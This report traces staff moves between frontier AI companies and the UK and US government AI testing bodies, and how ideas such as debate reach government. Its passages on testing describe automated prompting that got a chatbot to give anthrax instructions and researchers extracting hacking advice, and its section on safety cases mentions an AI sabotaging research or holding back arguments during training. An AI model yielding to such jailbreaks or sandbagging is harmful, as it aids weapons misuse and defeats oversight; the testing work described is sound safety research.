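# Staff Who Move Between Frontier AI Companies and Government, and the Influence They Carry

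## Government AI bodies and the people who move between them and AI companies

Since 2023 the British and American governments have each run a small body that tests the most capable AI models. Both bodies have hired senior people from the companies whose models they test, and officials have gone the other way, in the best-known cases to Anthropic. The movement of people, in either direction, between government and the firms it oversees or buys from is usually called the revolving door. The term tends to be accusatory. When Matt Clifford, who had advised two British prime ministers on AI, took a job at Anthropic in September 2026, the digital-rights campaigner Jan Penfrat (2026) responded, "Ah the beautiful revolving door". But the term also covers moves that nobody objects to, and using it does not establish that a given move does harm.

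Frontier AI companies train models at or near the most capable level that exists. Most of the people relevant to this subject worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, began as a London start-up in 2010. A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Researchers still change jobs among the three, so one person can be a former employee of two of them. Meta and several Chinese firms also train very capable models.

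### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a temporary unit called the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It also gave the institute three jobs: to test advanced systems, to do basic research on making them safe, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

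The case for a state body was that most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Testing for some dangers, such as help with weapons, also requires secret knowledge that only a government holds. Ministers said the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

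Those limits still hold. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Its central activity therefore depends on developers voluntarily granting pre-release access, which lets it test a model before the public can use it. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and UK AISI did not regain access for 17 days. The episode showed that the institute needs the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies.

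The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that "Security" better described what the team had always worked on, and that its work did not centre on free speech or on judging bias. This slightly simplified the history, since the 2023 paper had listed biased outputs among the institute's early tests.

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. The staff count excludes people working on policy, strategy and operations, many of whom came from the prime minister's office, the security services or start-ups. Company alumni are prominent at the institute, but its technical staff also came from universities and non-profit laboratories. Ten other countries,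 including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

The AI Security Institute has moved closer to the centre of government. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute would pass to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and the government has scrapped the science department that used to house it. Henry de Zoete became director in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. De Zoete, a technology founder and long-standing government adviser, had helped to set up the institute. He replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ and returned there. Neither of these two most recent directors came from a frontier developer. Alumni of those companies have held the technical posts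 below them, where people decide what to test and how.

### The US institute

The Biden administration created the American counterpart as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It has always belonged to the Commerce Department, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency better known for measurement and technical standards. It evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and it has a part in the administration's arrangements for testing such models before release. As in Britain, companies take part voluntarily.

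The US institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026. The same story reported that the institute had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lasted only days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of the parent institute has been filling in.

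It is less certain who directs the staff day to day. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials into the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but both suggest a larger role for the White House. A company that wants to shape American testing may therefore now gain more from an ally there than from one in the Commerce Department.

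### Advisers to the president and the prime minister

Both leaders have also kept a personal adviser on AI, who has few formal powers but a great deal of access. The US press calls this adviser the "AI czar". The first under President Trump was the venture capitalist David Sacks. In October 2026 Trump gave the role to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force. The group is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI, according to Duster (2026), *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Clayton shares its leadership with three other officials, and it has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its influence therefore comes from the president's backing.

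In Britain, two people in the table of moves below have held the post. Clifford was first, followed by Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI and was also chief technology officer of UK AISI. A former OpenAI employee therefore held the testing body's most senior technical post while advising the prime minister. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) promised a successor "in due course". Leung stayed on as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

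On 22 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still looking for a replacement, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which summarised a Guardian report. The role had widened to include preparing for AI's effect on employment, especially on new graduates, as well as frontier AI and the use of AI in public services. A labour economist might suit it as well as a former AI lab researcher.

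### Why governments hire from the companies

Training a frontier model takes more computing power than a university or ministry can usually buy, so most people who have trained one did so at a handful of companies. Few people can therefore advise a testing body on where a model's safeguards are likely to break or whether a developer's own test was hard.

The British government made this argument formally so that it could hire outside its own normal rules. Civil service posts are normally filled through fair and open competition, but the law lets the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, approve exceptions. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) describes two problems that UK AISI brought to the commission in 2024. The institute needed AI skills that it could not find elsewhere in government, and its candidates were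 used to getting from application to first day in about a week. The commission responded with "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for a defined type of role, after several technical and behavioural interviews, without asking permission each time. The commission then widened the scheme and extended it to other organisations. In exchange, it monitors the hires and publishes the exceptions for senior grades.

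Such exceptions give departments specialist skills "for a fixed period", in the commission's words, so people hired under them have to think about their next job from the start.

Pay gives staff a reason to leave government for AI companies. In the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for technical staff, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The top figure is an unusual combination of £74,605 in ordinary civil service salary and a £70,395 "technical allowance", and the pension contribution is worth about another £21,600. That is generous for Whitehall. The institute's *Director AISI*, an advertisement for the head of the organisation, offered at most £162,500, only £17,500 more than a top researcher gets. Frontier developers can pay a senior researcher several million dollars a year, much of it in shares.

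The institute attracts staff with things other than pay, including early access to several companies' models and freedom from product deadlines. The pay gap still supports two opposite interpretations of why people move. Someone who gives up most of their income to work for the state probably cares about the work, which is evidence against the idea that companies plant their staff in government. But the same person also knows they could gain a great deal by going back.

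### The main moves

The table lists the best-known cases. It cannot show how often staff move, because moves by junior staff seldom make the news and the table omits people who never moved.

| Name | From | To | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AISI; later also prime minister's AI adviser | 2023 to September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, earlier OpenAI | UK AISI | By early 2024, to 2026 |
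| Chris Summerfield | Google DeepMind and University of Oxford | UK AISI | By early 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then the non-profit Alignment Research Center | US institute | April 2024 |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic | US institute | April 2026, for a few days |
| Elizabeth Kelly | US institute | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | US National Security Council | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | White House | Anthropic, as an adviser | 2025 |
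| Matt Clifford | Prime minister's AI adviser; chair of a UK research agency | Anthropic | September 2026 |

The people who went into government were mostly technical researchers and came from all three companies, while the four who left it were policy officials and advisers who all went to one company. Clifford was still chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research for the British state, when he joined Anthropic. He agreed to remain chair until 6 November, as the science minister, McDonald (2026), told a parliamentary committee.

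UK AISI has lost some of its best-known technical staff. By November 2026 it listed Irving as its former chief scientist. *Chief Research Officer*, another of the institute's 2026 advertisements, sought a co-leader with the credibility to deal directly with frontier laboratories and the independence that a public institution requires. Both demands are reasonable, but critics are most likely to question the independence of the people who most easily meet the demand for credibility.

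### How a move can carry influence

A person who changes sides can carry influence by four routes.

- **Expertise** is knowledge of how to do something, such as how to train a model or get past its safeguards. A government may gain from it without the former employer gaining anything.
- **Ideas** are beliefs about which dangers matter, what counts as good evidence and which remedies are sensible. They can spread to colleagues who never worked for a company.
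- **Contacts** are the people who will answer a call. They are worth more where testing is voluntary, since nobody can order a developer to cooperate.
- **Career incentives** work through the job a person hopes to have next. An official who may want to work for a company has a reason not to offend it, whether or not anyone has made an offer.

The worry behind all four is capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. Capture can involve a bargain, such as a lenient decision in return for a job. Cultural capture happens without a bargain, when officials who share a background, social standing and assumptions with the industry come to see problems as it does. UK AISI has no rules to relax, so capture there would be less obvious, affecting things like which dangers it chooses to test for and what advice it gives ministers.

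A person's influence is easily confused with a company's, but the two can work in opposite directions. Suppose a former OpenAI researcher persuades ministers to make testing compulsory, using a method the researcher first worked on at OpenAI. The researcher and an idea from the company have both had influence, but OpenAI's commercial interests may have suffered. A company can also get what it wants without any former employees in government, through ordinary lobbying or because the government fears losing access to its models. Crediting a result to a move therefore requires asking what would have happened without that person or company, since an academic in the same post might have built much the same tests.

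Governments have a clear reason to listen to a company that trains the most capable models, and much of that reason would disappear if the company stopped training them. Would its influence disappear too, or would the people and ideas it had already sent into government preserve it?

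## What former lab researchers do inside the UK AI Security Institute

If people already in government could preserve a company's influence, they would do it through their ordinary work of choosing what to study, hiring, testing models and reporting the results to ministers. UK AISI has had former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff in senior technical posts since its first months, and enough of its work is public to trace this possible influence from hiring to Downing Street.

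### Three careers

Geoffrey Irving co-led a Google Brain project on neural networks that prove theorems, then led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography from the AI safety non-profit LawZero. At OpenAI, he proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge as a way to tackle alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. He left DeepMind for the institute in December 2023, started there in April 2024 as a research director, and later became chief scientist.

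Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved partly because safety research was progressing slowly. Every existing technique still had conceptual or experimental problems to solve before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of them for years. He wanted governments to understand the risks while they could still act on them. He also expected to make more difference at the institute, because few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

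Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety work inside a company can make AI safer but also speed up its development. He accepted the argument that the benefit outweighs the harm in many cases, but found such arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

Irving's essay was partly a recruitment advertisement and ends with an invitation to apply, so it was unlikely to dwell on unflattering motives. Still, it does not seem written to protect OpenAI or DeepMind. Irving wrote that market forces constantly push the companies to put speed ahead of caution, and that governments have a key role in helping them coordinate on something safer. He did share some of the companies' outlook, including the beliefs that most of their staff and leaders mean well and that good technical solutions will come if researchers get enough time. Those beliefs could be signs of cultural capture, but plenty of academics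 who never worked for a company hold them too.

Irving had unusual freedom to choose his work. Most of the institute's technical staff were then testing models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, so before accepting the job he asked what he would do. He was asked for his own ideas and wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. He spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. His cases dealt with loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. He also advised on the institute's testing and diplomacy, and went to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul with the British delegation. Much of this influence was his own, because although OpenAI and DeepMind had trained him, neither had any obvious interest in a government researcher asking them to prove that their systems were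 safe.

In May 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving, for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the institute his favourite job to date. He is now cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligence, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him on its podcast. Several colleagues from the institute's alignment team joined him there. This is the clearest case of Irving recruiting people he had worked with, and it moved staff from government to a non-profit.

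Jade Leung brought different expertise, having led governance at OpenAI, a job more about policy and rules than about training models. She left in 2023 to become the new institute's chief technology officer (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). In August 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer made her his AI adviser in place of Matt Clifford. She reported to Starmer and the technology secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute.

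That arrangement let test results reach decision-makers more directly, since one of the people running the institute could now brief the prime minister herself. But Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* pointed out that the institute, which was losing its founding director at about the same time, was no longer her sole focus.

Leung's remit as adviser went well beyond safety. When she stepped down, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres, according to the Cabinet Office announcement. Clifford had recommended the zones to the government in January 2025, seven months before Leung became adviser, and ministers would very likely have built them whoever held the post. The zones are therefore weak evidence of a former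 employee serving the industry, even though frontier developers need data centres.

The main worry that Leung expressed in public also reached Downing Street directly from the heads of AI companies, without a former employee to carry it. She told the New York Times in 2026 that what kept her up at night was how slowly governments move compared with the technology. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, had heard much the same in 2023 from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalled them telling him in a meeting that AI's abilities were accelerating and that the pace surprised even them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

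Leung stayed on when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, and he kept her as an adviser after she gave up her full-time jobs. She had left OpenAI three years earlier, and her standing now came from her work in government. She has not gone back to work for an AI developer.

Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, continued his academic career while working for years at DeepMind, where he helped develop an AI system that drafts statements a divided group of people can agree on. At the institute he became a research director and worked on AI's effects on society. He was the senior author of a study of political persuasion by chatbots, published in *Science*, which the institute features among its main work. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with AI models about political issues. How developers fine-tuned a model and instructed it to argue affected its persuasiveness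 more than tailoring the arguments to each person did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Summerfield's interest in persuasion clearly owes something to his time at DeepMind, but a developer would not pay for the result. He has also criticised a favourite topic of safety researchers, "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp*, which he and colleagues at the institute published in 2025, compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when scientists were too quick to see human traits in animals and relied too much on anecdotes. The criticism was awkward for researchers who warn about scheming, several of them at frontier developers, but useful to people who want the subject to get less attention, so it is weak evidence of whose side Summerfield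 was on. It does suggest that the institute's DeepMind alumni did not share one position, because Irving was spending most of his time on loss of control.

### How many of the staff came from frontier developers

Nobody has published a count of the institute's staff who came from AI companies. The New York Times reported that staff came from intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies, but gave no numbers for each. A caption in the same article described the institute as "staffed by alumni from OpenAI and Google", which makes company alumni sound like most of the staff.

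Irving, Leung and Summerfield are three former lab researchers among about 100 technical staff. The true number is at least that, since this count includes only people senior enough for their moves to make the news. Author lists on the institute's papers add little because they give only a researcher's present employer, so somebody who spent four years at DeepMind is listed the same way as somebody fresh from a doctorate. Staff profiles and personal websites fill some of the gaps, but mostly for senior people.

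The New York Times also reported that many staff had walked away from multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. That would include people who turned down an offer and never worked for a developer, so it doesn't show how many are former employees. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a tech job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. A guess consistent with this limited evidence is that between five and 20 of the technical staff previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

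The seniority of lab alumni probably matters more than their number. For about two years, they held the posts of chief technology officer, chief scientist and research director. All three came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or both. None had worked for Anthropic, which is relevant to the institute's best-known test.

### How the institute gets access to models

UK AISI cannot require developers to hand over a model, so it has to offer something in exchange. Developers get a list of weaknesses from expert testers at the British taxpayer's expense, and the institute gets access that outsiders do not have. Anthropic and OpenAI gave its testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institute has also signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research.

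Former company researchers are valuable at this stage because they know what to ask for. Someone who has worked on a model's safeguards knows that a test through the public interface can miss a lot, and which internal details would help. But according to the New York Times, the institute's researchers still do not learn how developers trained the models. Without those details, they can show that a safeguard breaks but will find it harder to work out why, or to tell whether a developer has removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse.

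Much of the testing consists of repeated attempts to get past a chatbot's refusals. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot for a list of what they would need to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it listed the materials and equipment and gave step-by-step instructions. The testers pass what they find to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

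### The Mythos test

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its results six days after the announcement.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of exercise. In "capture the flag" tasks, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Until April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level tasks, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of them. The other exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimated would take a human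 about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

The simulated network was vulnerable and undefended, so the researchers could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The journalist Quinn led his report with this limitation. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, also relayed Drew Breunig's observation that the model got further the more the testers spent on running it.

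The test matters to the question of favouritism because a frightening result was good news for Anthropic. The company had just said that its model was too dangerous to release, and sceptics suspected it of exaggerating. An independent government test was about the best answer it could have hoped for, and Willison took the results as support for Anthropic's claims. In a case like this, a tester would have had reason to make the model look strong whether they wanted to please the developer or alarm ministers.

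The institute's next step fits neither motive very well. It ran the same kinds of test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported in a later post that both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's model had substantially exceeded earlier trends in AI's cyber abilities, though it could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend. The comparison made Anthropic's model somewhat less distinctive. According to the research group Epoch AI, sceptics cited the similarity between the two models as a reason to doubt the alarm, because the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to any catastrophe. If the institute had wanted to protect Anthropic's story, it could have left the comparison to somebody else.

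Old loyalties are also an unlikely explanation, since Irving, Leung and Summerfield had no history with Anthropic. The institute's best-known tie to the company was through its chair, Ian Hogarth, an early investor who sold his stake after joining the institute.

### When developers withheld their models

In September 2026, the institute's access briefly looked most secure with the companies its senior staff knew best, as it should have been if contacts were how the institute got that access. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. That same week, the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model while Leung, formerly of OpenAI, was still its chief technology officer.

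American policy explains the difference better. Over the summer, the Trump administration had banned exports of the previous generation of Mythos. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington.

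Then the White House made the request that shut the institute out for 17 days, and OpenAI also stopped sending its models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies". The stated aim, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners saw the models. Having a former OpenAI manager in a senior post did not prevent this.

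Politicians won back Britain's access to AI models for testing. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for it and gave some of the credit to a summit King Charles hosted for ministers and technology executives. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softening of the American stance on international safety work. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement would last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

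So personal contacts may make cooperation with a willing company quicker and better informed. They count for little once the company's own government objects.

### Where the results go

Developers usually hear the institute's findings first and get detail that the public does not. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre uses the institute's work on cyberattacks in its advice to businesses. Other governments learn from the institute too. It has worked with its American counterpart on testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and in 2025 the two countries agreed to exchange staff between the institutes. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including in the US, use the British institute's free testing software, Inspect. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre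 the following year. Some of the know-how that other governments received may have started at OpenAI or DeepMind, but it reached them through a British public body, and by then neither company controlled it.

The route to ministers was most visible in late November 2026. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and the next day he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

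Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent verification and making the most of AI's benefits. Verification might involve independent experts working inside the companies. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he told MPs that his intervention had come from the institute, from other leaders and from direct conversations with "the leading players in the labs". He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date.

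That makes it very hard to say how much the institute's company alumni contributed. Irving had announced his departure six months earlier, Leung had moved to advisory roles, and de Zoete, one of the two directors who signed the letter, was not a company alumnus. The alumni may have already passed on their view of the risks, colleagues with no company background may have reached the same view from the test results, and Burnham may have heard it directly from the chief executives.

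It is also unclear whose interests the prime minister's principles would serve. Burnham said that some people in the industry now wanted governments to intervene. But Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may support independent verification in general but be less keen on it when the verifier is about to publish a report.

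### Do the testers go easy on former employers?

The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Google's Gemini. In the spring of 2026, Davies and his team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. This failure of OpenAI's safeguards became public even though the institute's chief scientist and chief technology officer had both once worked for the company.

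This is decent evidence against crude favouritism, but it cannot rule out subtler kinds. When every model fails, the results don't show whether one company was treated better than another. A tester could help a former employer by reporting a weakness privately and leaving it out of the published results, or by allowing that company more time for repairs. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Even the New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot that gave out the anthrax recipe. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since publishing a method for getting weapons instructions out of a model is dangerous, but it means the public has to take the institute's even-handedness largely on trust.

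Dependence on the companies is a more serious problem than loyalty to a former employer, because it would affect even a tester who had never worked in industry. After Anthropic bypassed the institute in September, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The government may have said so little because it knew the obstacle was in Washington. It may also have been reluctant to embarrass a company whose next model it hoped to see. Either way, a regulator with legal powers could have been blunter.

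The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, had raised a version of this problem in February 2025, when the British government gave the AI Security Institute its current name and announced its partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, warned that superficial checks might clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. AI Now said the evaluation of such systems "must be insulated from industry partnerships". On this view, even an institute with no former company staff would be too close to the developers if it relied on them for access and helped them fix their products.

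But the institute got the non-public tools and safeguard details through the kind of partnership that AI Now distrusts, and a more insulated tester would probably have found less. The institute's defenders mostly point to its results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri called it "highly effective" and credited it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out. Sunak argued that companies cannot "mark their own homework", and Davies said that they "actually strengthen their system with us". Davies's point is a good reason to do the work, but it also describes a service to the developers, and it does not answer Khlaaf's criticism.

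By the autumn of 2026 the press was asking whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry called the institute's work "invaluable" and wanted to protect its access to talent. But they concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. They listed the lack of a statutory power to demand access among ten gaps in British law.

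A power to insist on seeing models would do more to reduce favouritism than a ban on hiring company alumni. Testers would have less reason to stay on good terms with developers, and officials' old contacts would matter less. The institute would still need people who know how to break safeguards, and many of them would have learned it at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The power would also be limited in a way British law cannot change, because most of the leading developers are American and may have to answer to the US government first.

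## How ideas from AI companies enter government

Besides attacking models, UK AISI funds research and helps ministers decide what to ask of developers. In both of these roles it has worked with ideas that began among people who were at OpenAI or had recently left. One is AI safety via debate, a way of training AI in which two systems argue and a weaker judge decides who is right. Another is the safety framework, a developer's published policy tying stronger safeguards to stated levels of model capability. Both ideas can be traced through dated documents, so readers can examine what advanced them at each step.

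### Four routes and the traces they leave

Ideas from AI companies can reach government through staff who take government jobs, through publications, through lobbying, or through outside groups that advise both companies and officials.

If a person brought the idea with them, their new employer should take it up soon after they arrive, their name should be on the work, and interest should drop when they leave. If the idea spread through publication alone, people with no tie to its authors should take it up as readily as former colleagues do. Evidence of lobbying includes submissions, records of meetings, and legal wording that shifts towards what a company asked for. Evidence of an outside group's influence includes drafts by the group that are older than the company's or government's version, and signs that the group advised whoever wrote that version.

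The timing of an idea's appearance in government is, by itself, weak evidence of how it got there, because the field is so small that the same people write the papers, advise the companies and sit on government boards. Better evidence comes from cases where one route was closed, which can show whether the idea reached government anyway. Knowing the route still does not settle whose interests the idea serves.

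### How debate works

People train chatbots partly by rewarding the answers they prefer, which works only if they can recognise a good answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, proposed a way around this limit in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

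The example is a question about where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The argument follows this single line until it reaches a point the judge can settle, without the judge ever seeing a full list of each place's pros and cons.

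Whether debate rewards honesty depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that whether this holds in a given setting is a question for experiments, but they proved a result about an idealised version. Let H be a judge who can do only quick checks. If one AI offers the judge an argument x about a question q, the judge can settle any question for which some x makes H(q, x) "yes". These problems form a class called NP, whose answers are easy to check even if they are hard to find. If an opponent can reply with y, the claim stands only if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) is "yes" for every possible y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can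 solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers is an example of why the judge needs to check so little. Alice states how many primes there are below a huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Each round halves the range, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers takes about n rounds.

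The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and does not account for human prejudice or fatigue. The 2018 experiment was also modest. The judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels that the two debaters chose. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

OpenAI never settled on debate as the way to make AI safe. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and his co-author Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, disagreed in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Irving doubted this would hold once models were more capable than the people supervising them.

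### From OpenAI to a government grant programme

At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. She found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but could not fix one. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and tangled that neither side could find the flaw. If the honest debater complained, the dishonest one could ask exactly where the mistake was. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

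Irving kept working on the problem after he moved to DeepMind. He, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras devised a version of debate in which an honest debater can always win without doing vastly more work than a liar. But the debaters had to write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge, which defeated much of the purpose of debating.

UK AISI's alignment team began publishing on debate in May 2025, about a year after Irving started there. *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025) introduced a series of posts on debate, and Irving co-wrote the first ones. The team's agenda, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, set out a plan to break proposals for aligning AI into safety cases, find the gaps, and pay outside specialists to fill them, with debate as the worked example.

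In the resulting document, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagined a company using an AI system to do AI research, and asked how the company could show that the system was not sabotaging the work. The company would have to defend four claims:

1. The system has learned to play the debate game well.
2. Playing it well means giving honest answers, apart from a small share of errors.
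3. The system will not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Each claim had a gap. For example, a system might hold back good arguments during training so that training would not reinforce them, and nobody knows how to rule this out. Buhl and colleagues did not think a strong safety argument of this kind was yet possible.

The team's answer to obfuscated arguments came a month later, in joint work with Google DeepMind. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probability of each. Alice wins by showing that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, Bob can give low probabilities and she can't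 show that they are wrong. The method also rejects some correct arguments, those whose conclusion would change if the probabilities shifted slightly.

The main theorem in the earlier version defined this sensitivity incorrectly. A July 2026 revision corrected the error and credited three new co-authors, from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, with finding it. Irving had left the institute by then.

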